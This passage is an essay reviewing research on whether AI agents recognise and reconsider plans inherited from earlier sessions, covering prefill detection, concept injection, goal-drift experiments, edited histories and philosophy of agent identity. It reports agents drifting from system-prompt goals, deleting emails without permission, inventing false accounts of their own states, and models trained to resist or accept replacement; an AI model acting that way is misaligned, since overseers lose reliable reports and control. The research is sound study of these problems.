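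This is recognition only in a weak sense, because the model would process the same words just as easily if a stranger had happened to write them. Similarly, a person can find her old essay easy to read because it is phrased as she would phrase it, without remembering that she wrote it.

### Commitments to a topic

The same study found something more like an intention. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave models open-ended prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", fifty times each. The assistant-trained model chose the same topic much more often than the version without that training. They conclude that the assistant-trained model settles on a topic before it produces its first word.

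The researchers then wrote the start of the model's answer, for instance "Haggis is". This opening fitted the model's plan when the prompt had asked about haggis. It usually didn't fit after the open-ended prompt, and the model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher in all eight subject areas they tried. The effect was reversed in the version without assistant training, perhaps because the opening narrowed down a topic that the model hadn't yet decided on.

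The topics cluster, unlike the models' answers in the secret-choice experiment. But a model that makes the same choice nearly every time would make it again in a new run with the same prompt. The commitment comes from the prompt and the model's training rather than from a decision that only the model in that run could remember.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. A model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and uses them when it produces later tokens. Using a technique called patching, the researchers replaced the stored results for the user's question with those for a related question and left the results for the answer unchanged.

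In one version, the model freely chose a food, such as pizza, and correctly reported that its answer had not been prefilled. After the researchers patched in the results for "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting", the model wrongly reported that someone had prefilled its answer. They could cause this mistake in all eight subject areas, though the best moment for the patch varied.

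In the other version, they did prefill "Haggis is" after the open-ended question. Before patching, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection. Patching in the results for the haggis question, or its counterpart, cut that probability to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The patch worked even when the researchers applied it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The model therefore didn't need to register the insertion while writing and could make the comparison when the question came up. The comparison also seems to be separate from the effect on entropy. When they applied only the part of the patch that lay along the internal patterns for surprise and entropy, the verdict didn't change, and the remaining part reproduced the whole effect.

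Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the model as comparing its answer with a stored intention. A simpler possibility is that it compares the answer with the question, since replacing everything the model has stored about a question comes close to replacing the question. A teacher who found an essay about pizza under the instruction "describe haggis" would also suspect that something had gone wrong, without knowing anything about the pupil's intentions. The experiment shows that the model's verdict depends on whether the answer fits what it has stored at the question, which could be an intention, the question itself or some mixture of the two.

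### A word the model disowned and then accepted

An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) partly avoids this difficulty. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

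He repeated the test, this time injecting a pattern that represents bread into the model's internal state while it processed the sentence. He had derived the pattern from the activity that the word "bread" normally produces in the model. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended, and it made up an explanation of why the sentence had made it think of bread. In one such case, it then decided that its explanation was bizarre and withdrew it.

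Lindsey found that injecting the pattern for the matching word had a bigger effect than injecting one for another word, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. Injecting the matching pattern later, during the question about intent, didn't have a similar effect, so the model wasn't just responding to having bread in its internal state when it answered. Its answer seems to have depended on something from before the inserted word. Because the question stayed the same, the simpler explanation of the patching experiment is less plausible here. Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to check that the injection hadn't overwritten what it had read.

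The result still doesn't show how much the earlier state resembles an intention. That state may represent only that "bread" is a likely next word. Similarly, a person who has just walked past a bakery can nearly say "bread" without having decided to say it.

The invented explanations deserve even less trust. In a different experiment, Lindsey warned models that he might inject a concept and asked if they noticed one. Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named it about 20 per cent of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this with large open-source models, which could often tell that something was unusual but could not reliably say what it was. They tended to make up an answer, typically a common, concrete word. A model that correctly reports interference may therefore still give a false account of it.

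Lindsey stresses that introspection still usually fails, and that injecting patterns creates a situation that a model never meets in ordinary use. The newest model he tested was Opus 4.1, which later models have replaced. Asvin G. and Lindsey used models that were well behind the leading ones, mostly with prompts of about a sentence. They say they don't know how recognition works in a long job, where a model's own output alternates with files and the results of commands. Wang and colleagues tested newer models on longer records but couldn't examine their internal states. None of these studies tested a new session that starts from an earlier session's notes, where the model would have no earlier state to consult.

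### Acceptance as evidence of authorship

Suppose someone shows Opus 4.5 a piece of reasoning that is equally likely to be its own or an insertion, and it says "me". In the preference tests, it accepted all of its own text and about 65 per cent of inserted reasoning that opposed its preferences. If those rates apply, the probability that the reasoning is its own is:

P(own | accepts) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.65) ≈ 0.61

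Its acceptance raises the probability only from 50 to 61 per cent. The same calculation for Wu's human raters gives about 52 per cent, assuming they would never object to a choice they really made.

A "not me" answer from Opus 4.5 is much stronger evidence in this setting, since it never gave that answer about its own text there. But this doesn't hold in general. Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful coding work, so its denials about coding records are very weak evidence. Anyone relying on a model's answers about authorship needs to know its error rates for that kind of text and way of asking.

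Acceptance might seem to matter more for endorsement, since a person can endorse a plan she didn't make, as the hiker did. Someone who accepts a swapped photograph is wrong about what she chose, but she may sincerely like the face she is holding. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people can come to like an option more after an experimenter has passed it off as their choice. Their acceptance is based on a mistake, but it may help produce a real preference. Whether that makes the preference their own depends partly on whether endorsement must have the right history, as Mele and Christman think.

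When inserted text began its answer, Opus 4.5 went along with the text in 28 per cent of cases and afterwards said the text wasn't its own. This is the same gap between authorship and endorsement, but in the opposite direction. Resisting the text is closer to withholding endorsement than detecting it is, because resistance depends on what the text recommends. But a model that returns to its usual preference for indie games may only be showing a strong habit, and a model that goes along with half a sentence may only be finishing it.

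Models objected least when they were told to continue and were not asked who wrote the plan. An agent that resumes work from a progress file is usually in that situation, so its failure to object is very weak evidence that an earlier session of the same agent made the plan.

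## Whether AI agents reassess the plans they inherit

An agent can notice that the plan it is following is bad even if it doesn't realize that someone else made it. If an agent in a new session finds that earlier work went against the user's instructions, it has good reason to reconsider the plan, whoever wrote it. In experiments, agents often continue with the plan anyway, though this varies a lot between models and tasks.

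### Drifting from an assigned goal

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, gave each agent the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals required buying different stocks. Every simulated quarter, the agent received market data and used tools to buy and sell.

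Goal drift is a tendency to depart from an assigned goal over time. In one version of the task, the researchers pressured the agent with news stories and emails that favoured the other goal, such as investor complaints, but did not order it to change. In another, they used the system prompt to instruct the agent to pursue the other goal temporarily, for example by building up profits until the fund reached a set size, and then to switch back.

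An agent could drift by buying the wrong stocks or by failing to sell wrong stocks it already held. The score for purchases was the drop in the share of available money spent on the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure. If the share was 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score was 0.2.

All four models drifted to some extent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, and its purchases never drifted in 240 runs that involved switching goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing the temporary goal. The models generally erred more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones, as one would expect of agents that apply the right goal to new decisions without reconsidering old ones.

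How far back the instructions are in the context explains little of agents' drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated until it filled the same space, drift was nearly always much lower. They then tested whether agents copy the pattern in their context by keeping the user's messages but replacing the agent's own replies and tool calls with random strings. An agent that merely copied the pattern would produce nonsense instead of trading. Models did worse as the random examples accumulated, and the ones that had drifted most before tended to do worst. However, most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this only suggestive evidence for pattern-matching.

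They also swapped the models' histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history, and Sonnet bought wrong stocks for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not significant either, and Sonnet still did far better than GPT-4o mini with both histories.

### Taking over a weaker agent's history

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, made such takeovers their main experiment and used newer models. They scored drift by what the agent currently held:

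*D* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*) / *T*

Here *A* is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, *M* the money in stocks that don't, and *T* the total budget. The score is 0 if everything fits, 1 if nothing does, and 0.25 if three-quarters of the money is in stocks that fit and the rest is in stocks that don't. An agent that corrects its course can return to 0, which wasn't possible with Arike and colleagues' cumulative score for purchases.

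Every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 quarters under direct pressure to abandon profit, with at most small fluctuations. The researchers then gave the other models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same kind of pressure on their own, generally moved the portfolio even further from the goal. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

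In a harder test, GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 32 quarters and continued for another ten after it should have switched to profit. When other models took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently brought its score back to 0 within ten quarters. Most of the others recognized that the goal was now profit and spent new money accordingly, but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

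Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt explicitly told agents to use the whole budget. Others might call it incomplete work by an agent that has the right goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists several competing proposals for measuring drift and reports no agreed standard. Either way, a rule that has an agent review only its next step wouldn't catch this problem, because the agent also has to review what earlier steps have left in place.

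How well the models follow system prompts in general doesn't explain which ones drifted. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time, which fits their good results. But Qwen3-235B, which drifted readily in takeovers, was next best on this test, and the Gemini models did very badly. Clear wording helped some models. GPT-5-mini kept perfectly to the goal only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

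The researchers also tested models on their own histories. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore dropped its own plan, although it had continued GPT-4o mini's. The two tests differed in length and in how the conflict arose, so these results don't show that it is more likely to keep another agent's plan than its own.

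Inherited drift was much weaker in a second task, in which agents ordered a queue of emergency patients. The system prompt told them to put insured patients first, but they faced pressure to go by medical need. Only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini in the pressure version. Menon and colleagues think the drift was weaker mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. Earlier drift may also have less lasting effect on a queue, since an agent can correct the order by sorting it again. A high drift score isn't always a sign of bad judgement, since many people would think better of an agent that drifted towards treating the sickest patients first.

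The main takeover test used a single GPT-4o mini run as the inherited history, with ten repetitions for each model. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and how the newer ones would do on the trading task is an open question.

### An answer shown as the model's own

In these takeovers, GPT-4o mini's actions appeared in the new model's context as the new model's own past actions. A model might be more willing to abandon a plan if told that another agent had made it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on single answers instead of plans.

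Researchers asked models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. In a second turn, they told the model what another, fictitious model had answered and how accurate that model supposedly was, then asked for a final answer. Sometimes the model could see its own first answer, and sometimes the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

Seeing the first answer made the model less likely to change it, but only when the model was told the answer was its own. In that case, it changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when the answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the adviser's answer was blank. When the researchers attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, the change rates were 31.3 per cent with the answer hidden and 33.2 per cent with it visible, which is not a significant difference.

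The model did more than copy. In another test, it had to say which of two numbers was even. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer in 74.5 per cent of trials, compared with 8.8 per cent when they showed its real answer.

To judge whether such persistence is reasonable, Kumaran and colleagues worked out how confident the model ought to be after receiving advice. If *c* is its initial confidence and *a* is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, the probability that its first answer is right is:

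P = (1 − *a*)*c* / [(1 − *a*)*c* + *a*(1 − *c*)]

If a model is 80 per cent confident in its answer and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to about 63 per cent, and it should keep its answer. More generally, it should keep its answer whenever its initial confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. When its answer was hidden, the model switched far too readily. Against an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy, it changed its answer more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 96 per cent.

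When the model saw its own answer, it made the opposite error. With no advice, its confidence in that answer was on average 0.21 higher than it should have been, although it had learned nothing new. Bratman's reasons for keeping an intention don't justify this overconfidence. The model had already reopened the question, so keeping its answer saved no thought, and nobody had made arrangements that depended on that answer. Someone who sticks with the theatre to avoid replanning also has no reason to become more confident that the play is better than the quartet.

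This apparent bias isn't always harmful. When an adviser disagreed, the model's confidence was on average 0.30 too low if its own answer was hidden and 0.09 too high if that answer was visible. The model's tendency to stick with its own answer partly offset its oversensitivity to criticism. By Bratman's two-tier test, this habit might be worth having for a model that is oversensitive to criticism, though removing the oversensitivity would be better.

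GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but all these models are old, and a quiz answer is much simpler than a plan. If the effect extends to plans, telling an agent that a plan came from its own earlier session could make it less willing to reconsider the plan, and attributing the same plan to another agent could remove that reluctance. Neither label alone is strong evidence of whether the plan is good.

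### When the record and the world disagree

Some systems edit an agent's history before another session continues from it, for example by rewriting a failed step as a success. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that this can backfire, although it might seem a good way to stop the new session from copying old mistakes.

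In their first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or a venue in each square, by looking up the correct entries. The researchers stopped the agents at 319 points where an agent had made a wrong entry. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from the same faulty grid with different versions of the history. The score was the share of the next few unfinished squares, usually including the faulty one, that ended up correct.

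| History | Squares right at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Error rewritten as a correct step | 44% |
| Error kept, with a note giving the correct entry | 66% |
| Error kept, with a note containing no useful information | 51% |

The rewritten history contained the correct entry, so a model that copied what it saw should have done better with it than with the unedited history. More plausibly, models use the history to see what remains to be done and don't go back to squares that appear finished. This explains only part of the loss, because more of it occurred on other squares than on the one with the error. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of honesty, because the truthful note came in a user message and made clear that something still needed fixing, while the false version was in the agent's own record.

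Pakhomov and colleagues chose cases where something had gone wrong, but the problem isn't rare on this task. In the runs they drew from, agents declared the job finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those the grid held a wrong entry that the software had confirmed as set.

In a second experiment, an agent changed a database partway through an everyday task, such as sending an email. The researchers then kept or undid the change and, independently, left a message in the history saying that the change had succeeded or failed. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on to complete the whole task.

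| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 28% | 49% |
| Failed | 45% | 38% |

Agents did better with whichever message was true. The researchers tested six more models, and the pattern was clear in six of the eight overall. Part of the effect may come from the wording, because the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success message was the software's ordinary confirmation.

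The models used more than the record, however. GPT-5.5 repeated the request in about half of the runs in which the change was missing and in 16 per cent of those in which it was present, with little difference between the two messages, so it must have been picking up something from the database. Claude Sonnet 5 relied more on the message. When the change was present but the history reported a failure, it repeated the request in 53 per cent of runs. Where the original change had added a record, it often added a duplicate, which in a real shop could mean sending a customer the same order twice.

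When an agent resumes a plan, it therefore needs to check whether the plan still makes sense and whether the record of its progress is correct. The second check is often easy, because the agent can look in the database. It matters most before a step that would do harm if repeated, or one that depends on earlier work having succeeded.

### Continuing, repairing or starting over

An agent that finds something wrong with its plan can patch the plan or discard it. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) let the agent choose. When an agent repeatedly failed at one step of a task on a live website, the model decided whether its plan was salvageable. If it was, the agent continued from the last successful step, and otherwise it wrote a new plan. One round of this substantially improved results for all three small models tested. The improvement supports reconsidering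 a plan after a clear failure, but it doesn't show which option was better, because the models chose between them.

In *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a successor completes only what remains of another agent's task, and the software counts a step as done only when there is live evidence for it. Across five environments, this was about as accurate as having a strong agent do the full task, at 22 to 35 per cent of the cost. Some of the saving may come from using cheaper models, since the method moves work between models.

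The study of interrupted coding jobs by KC and Budathoki is less informative here, because no successor started afresh. It does show why an agent shouldn't assume that an inherited job needs more work. In 61 of 181 handovers the code was already correct, and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 that needed completing, successors with no record finished 14 to 24 per cent, depending on the model, and the most helpful kind of record raised this to 24 to 28 per cent. The researchers told successors to treat these records as evidence and to check the code before relying on them.

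Often an agent should keep most of a plan and change one part. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, for instance, a user changes a project's target region, but the option she chose earlier still stands. The new agent has to update the region without revisiting her choice. GPT-5.4, the best of six models, met every requirement in only 57.9 per cent of tasks, even with the full history. On average it met 94.5 per cent of the requirements in each task, so it typically failed by getting a detail or two wrong.

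Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, offers a general rule for these choices. He cites a benchmark of travel-planning agents in which Yuan and colleagues found that complete replanning and two more conservative strategies each did best in some conditions, much as neither bold nor cautious agents always won in the Tileworld. In Tewari's model, an agent should repair a plan instead of replacing it when:

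*L* + *r* + *σD*ᵣ < *p* + *σD*ₚ

*L* is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best new one, *r* and *p* are the costs of working out the repair and the new plan, and *D*ᵣ and *D*ₚ measure how much each would change the old plan. The remaining term, *σ*, is the price of each change to the people and other agents who were relying on the old plan. (If both options are worth less than giving up, the agent should give up or ask a human.)

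Suppose a repair would take 3 units of effort, change two steps and leave the plan 2 units worse than a new one, while a new plan would take 4 units of effort and change eight steps. If nobody else is relying on the plan, the agent should start over, since the repair's total of 5 is more than 4. If each changed step sets other people back 0.5 units, the totals are 6 for the repair and 8 for the new plan, so the agent should repair the plan.

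The damage from a broken step depends on how many later steps rely on it. Tewari shows that if one of *n* steps fails at random, the expected number of steps the agent must recheck is 1 + *R*/*n*, where *R* is the number of pairs in which one step depends, directly or indirectly, on the other. This is 1 for ten unrelated errands and 5.5 for a ten-leg journey in which each leg depends on the one before. An agent should therefore be quicker to replan the journey than the errands.

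Tewari also proves that if replanning takes no time or computation, the only reason to keep a plan that is worse than a new one is that others depend on it. On this view, as planning takes less time and computation, Bratman's point about limited time matters less, while his point about coordination remains. But the model assumes that replanning produces the best plan available. A new session without access to the reasons for an earlier session's choices may well produce a worse plan, however quickly. In the database migration, for example, it might schedule the payroll tables that the user had asked everyone to leave alone.

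The rule also applies only once the agent knows that something has failed. In the trading task, every purchase went through, and the only sign of trouble was that the portfolio no longer matched the system prompt. An agent that reconsiders plans only after an error would not reconsider this one, so it also needs to compare what it has inherited with its original instructions when it takes over. Even that might not be enough for the models that recognized the right goal and still kept the wrong stocks.

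## Whether the resumed AI agent is the one that made the plan

Nefsky and Tenenbaum's answer works for the diner because she decided to have the burrito and is now doing what she decided. It works for the website agent only if something formed an intention in the earlier session and that same thing is acting now. Philosophers disagree about whether language-model agents have intentions and about what such an agent is.

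These questions are separate from whether the agent is conscious. The diner's intention lasted all morning while she thought about her work. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) make a case that AI characters have intentions without taking a position on whether those characters are conscious.

### Whether the agent has intentions

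On Bratman's theory, an agent with an intention has to work out how to carry it out, rules out some options because of it, and tends not to reconsider it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists two more features that computer scientists took from him. The agent tracks whether its attempts succeed, and it doesn't have to intend every side effect it expects.

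In the middle of a session, the website agent does well on most of these. To build the password-reset form, it works out that it needs a page, a link that expires and an email template. It tests the form, reads the error message and tries again. Its tests also fill the server's log with junk entries. It may well expect this, but it wouldn't try to restore the entries if someone turned the log off.

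Agents are less reliable at ruling options out. For instance, the agent in the inbox test sometimes deleted emails without permission after compaction. Agents also vary in how much they resist reconsideration. Most of the trading agents kept their goal under direct pressure, whereas the models in Wu's experiment usually gave up their preferred answer. Wu's result is only weak evidence about plans, though, because a preference between two answers isn't a plan.

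People also forget restrictions and give in to pressure, so lapses like these don't show that an agent has no intentions. But a programmer can write all of these roles into a simple belief-desire-intention program, and many people would hesitate to say that such a program really intends anything.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers this test for agents in a simulated town, one of which started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. If such an agent invites its neighbours and prepares the venue, the easiest explanation is that it intends to hold the party.

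Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies the same reasoning to language. A model can invent a name for something new and then use the name to refer to it. Attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model explains this more easily than describing its machinery does. They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have these states.

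Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue by contrast that a model's words have literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, and that it can't plausibly have them. Anyone sure that "reset form next" means something in a progress file will suspect that one of these premises is false. Even if both are true, they concern the intentions needed for meaning, so a further argument would be needed to show that an agent can't intend to build a form.

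Goldstein and Levinstein take a more cautious view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world internally. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model only on lists of Othello moves, and could then read the position of the pieces from its internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But an agent can represent a board without intending to win. Goldstein and Levinstein think it matters whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but the evidence as a whole inconclusive. By their standard, experiments on goal drift are relevant evidence, and the results differ from model to model.

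Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common objection that a language model can't intend anything because it only predicts the next word. People who make this objection treat the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does, and they ignore the later training that optimizes the model for other things. Millière and Buckner also warn against reading too much into success, since a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason and fail when someone rewords the question. If the website agent builds the form only when the file uses a familiar phrase, its behaviour is poor evidence of a plan.

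### Whether it only plays a character that has them

Asvin G. and Lindsey describe another sceptical view, which they trace to a writer called Janus and to the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. On this view, a language model is a simulator that can continue text in the voice of any character it has learned about. After further training, it usually plays one of them, the helpful Assistant, but it doesn't especially identify with that character. "I'll build the reset form next" would then be like Macbeth's resolve to kill Duncan, which doesn't mean that the actor intends to kill anyone. Supporters can point out that a one-line prompt is enough to make the model play a pirate instead.

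Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that further training may turn simulation into what they call enaction, in which a model recognizes that it is acting and that its outputs will affect what it reads next. As part of their evidence, they had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write as one of eight characters, then read the text as the same character or another of the eight. The model was less uncertain about what came next when the characters matched, and least uncertain when both were the default Assistant. But an actor also finds the lines of his most familiar part easiest to follow, so this result is compatible with simulation. Asvin G. and Lindsey themselves think familiarity is part of the explanation.

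Keeling and Street accept that the model simulates a character, but argue that the character can have intentions. They compare this to a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what happens next by thinking about what the queen wants. But he predicts better by thinking about Roberta, who knows how the queen should behave, wants to enjoy the game and may step out of her part, so there is no need to count the queen as an extra mind.

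They argue that a chatbot has no counterpart to Roberta. Outside conversations, a model trained as an assistant behaves much like one without that training, and its output is hard to interpret as the work of a person with beliefs and desires. The simplest account is then that the model has no mind of its own but produces a character that has one.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks users project the character onto the conversation, much as viewers of a well-known animation attribute goals to triangles. Keeling and Street reply by comparing chatbots with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If two castaways disagreed about what Wilson wanted, they couldn't tell from the ball's behavior who was right. A chatbot responds, so two observers can test their predictions against its replies and correct them in the same way.

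This shows that observers are responding to something real in the conversation. For it to show that the character has intentions, interpretationism would have to be true, and Keeling and Street leave that open. Critics who think an intention must be a particular kind of internal state will want to look inside the model instead.

The philosopher David Chalmers's notions of quasi-belief and quasi-desire let us continue without settling this. A system has a quasi-belief or quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief or desire, whether or not it really has one. If we extend his terms to intentions, the website agent has at least a quasi-intention to build the form during a session. We can then ask whether the agent that has it is still there in the next session.

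### What might last from one session to the next

The table compares four things that "the agent" might refer to. The weights are the numbers inside a model that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use.

| The agent is | When the session ends | When several copies read one note | When a newer model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single run | It ends, even if someone saves the text | Each copy is a separate agent | The new run is a different agent, as any new run would be |
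| The weights | It continues unchanged | All the copies are one agent | The new model is a different agent |
| The character | It continues if a later run carries on the same character | There may be one character or several, depending on whether separate conversations can share one | It continues if the new model behaves similarly enough |
| The model with its files | It is inactive until the next session | The copies are either one agent working in several places or several agents with a part in common | Part of it has changed and part has not |

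*Against Coercion* (2026) gives some support to the view that the agent is a single run. It argues that, within a session, the model's internal processing carries beliefs and intentions forward from each token to the next. An agent with a lasting identity would need a memory that did the same across sessions. *Position* (2025) is more sceptical because a model doesn't recall its earlier commitments unless someone puts them back into its context.

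Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* defends a variant of the single-run view, in which we talk to a virtual entity that belongs to a thread (the memory of one conversation), not to the model or the hardware. Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers a similar entity as one possible meaning of "I" when a model uses it: the model plus the suspended state of one conversation. A thread can outlast a run, because it continues if a user reopens last week's conversation with its full text, even on another machine. But the website agent starts a new conversation with only a progress file, so on the most natural reading it is a new entity.

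In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) finds the search for the interlocutor's physical location interesting but thinks it is a dead end. For stored plans, the answer has at least one practical consequence, since it affects whether the new session can truthfully say that it made the plan.

Chalmers rejects the weights as a candidate, and Keeling and Street deny that the model itself has a mind. Plans pose a difficulty for treating the weights as the agent, because the same weights may be serving thousands of users. If one user asked for a password-reset form and another, in a separate session, asked to remove one, the weights would intend both, along with everything else users requested that day.

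Keeling and Street are the main defenders of the view that the character persists. They were responding to Birch, who points out that a data centre in Vancouver may produce one reply in a conversation and one in Virginia the next. Birch says that only the written record connects the replies, and claims that no plausible theory of personal identity fits such a case. In *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, Keeling and Street agree that no single piece of hardware holds the whole conversation, but this rules out only theories on which a person has to remain the same physical thing.

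Birch also compares the replies to the work of two doctors, one of whom succeeds the other. Keeling and Street grant that a doctor who takes over another's patients and clinical notes isn't psychologically continuous with her predecessor. But if the successor were an exact duplicate, with the same memories and dispositions, she presumably would be. They argue that two running copies of one model are like a doctor and her exact duplicate. That is plausible when both copies have the whole conversation, but a session that starts from a progress file written by another session is much more like the ordinary successor, who has the notes but not the memories.

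Keeling and Street's other example applies better across sessions. In *The Princess Bride*, several men in turn play the Dread Pirate Roberts. They think such a character can persist as long as enough of its dispositions and mental states carry over, so a newer model could continue a character that an older one began. But the character could survive while a particular intention is lost, since a new Roberts may not know which ship his predecessor meant to attack.

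*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) defends a version of the view that an agent is the model together with its files. It argues that people with severe amnesia keep their identity because it is spread over several systems, and proposes giving an agent several separate memory stores for the same reason. Clive Wearing fits this description, since he still loved his wife when he couldn't recall her last visit. But his love was part of him and affected what he did without his having to look it up, whereas a file has no effect until a model reads it.

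*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) similarly objects that what developers call memory is mostly storage, because the software replays notes into the prompt without building them into a lasting state. A defender could reply that Otto's notebook works much the same way. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds a problem that Otto may share. An agent can correctly state its role, goal and restrictions when asked about each, without all three ever being active together. The website agent might look up the plan in one file and the rule against touching payroll data in another, but never have both active when it writes the code.

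*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) raises another doubt. A model's output is partly random, so the same question with the same stored memories can produce answers that don't seem to come from a single agent. This matters little if the sessions only word their messages differently, but more if one reads the note and builds the form while another reads it and decides to replace the whole login system.

Asking the agent won't help, because its answer depends on how it was trained to define "I". In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on short exchanges that defined "I" as, for example, the weights, the running process or the model's preferences. The exchanges contained no preferences or values. They then told each model about an identical deployment, with the same weights, context and goals, and asked whether it was the same "me". Before training,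 under 1 per cent of answers were yes. After training, the figure was 70 per cent for models trained to identify with their weights, 83 per cent for those trained to identify with their preferences and 0 per cent for those trained to identify with the running process.

The training also changed what the models chose. Models that identified with their weights agreed to let an identical deployment replace them in 74 per cent of answers, but accepted replacement by an unrelated one in 18 per cent. Models that identified with the running process rarely accepted either. When asked how to set up a more capable successor, models trained to identify with their whole model family chose to make it a continuation of themselves in 48 per cent of answers, compared with 4 per cent without the training.

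These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho didn't test inherited plans. But the results suggest that an agent's claim that it made the plan may be better evidence about its training than about which theory is right.

### Parfit and Korsgaard on a shared note

Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity fits these cases well because its answer can be a matter of degree. As Keeling and Street summarize it, two stages of a person's life are psychologically connected when direct causal links join them, such as a memory, a lasting belief or the carrying out of a prior intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. An eighty-year-old woman can therefore be continuous with her six-year-old self even if she has forgotten her life at that age.

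Parfit thought any cause could provide the psychological links. He imagined a machine that records the exact state of someone's body, destroys the body and builds a replica on Mars, and he held that this would be about as good as ordinary survival. On this view, a file could provide the links between an AI agent's sessions. But a progress file preserves very little of the earlier session, while the machine's record is complete.

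Both sessions share many general dispositions, but these come from the weights and would have been the same even if the earlier session had never happened. They link the sessions only if the weights are part of the agent, as a person's brain is part of her. If each run is a separate agent, the shared dispositions are more like a resemblance between sisters. Parfit's theory alone is therefore not enough to decide between the candidates.

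Suppose three sessions start at once and read the same note. None has a better claim than the others to be the planner, and they can't all be identical with it, because there are three of them. Parfit said that a person who divides in two is neither of the resulting people, but that her relation to each contains what matters in survival. On his view, there is nothing further to discover about which session is really the planner. In practice, though, if each session treats the plan as its own, the website may end up with three reset forms.

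Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit in a 1989 essay, *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, arguing that people have to regard themselves as unified because they have to act. If the two halves of someone's brain wanted to go in different directions, they would still share one body and would need to agree on where to go. A similar need arises over time because most of what people do takes a while. Someone who starts writing a book has to think of the person who will finish it as herself.

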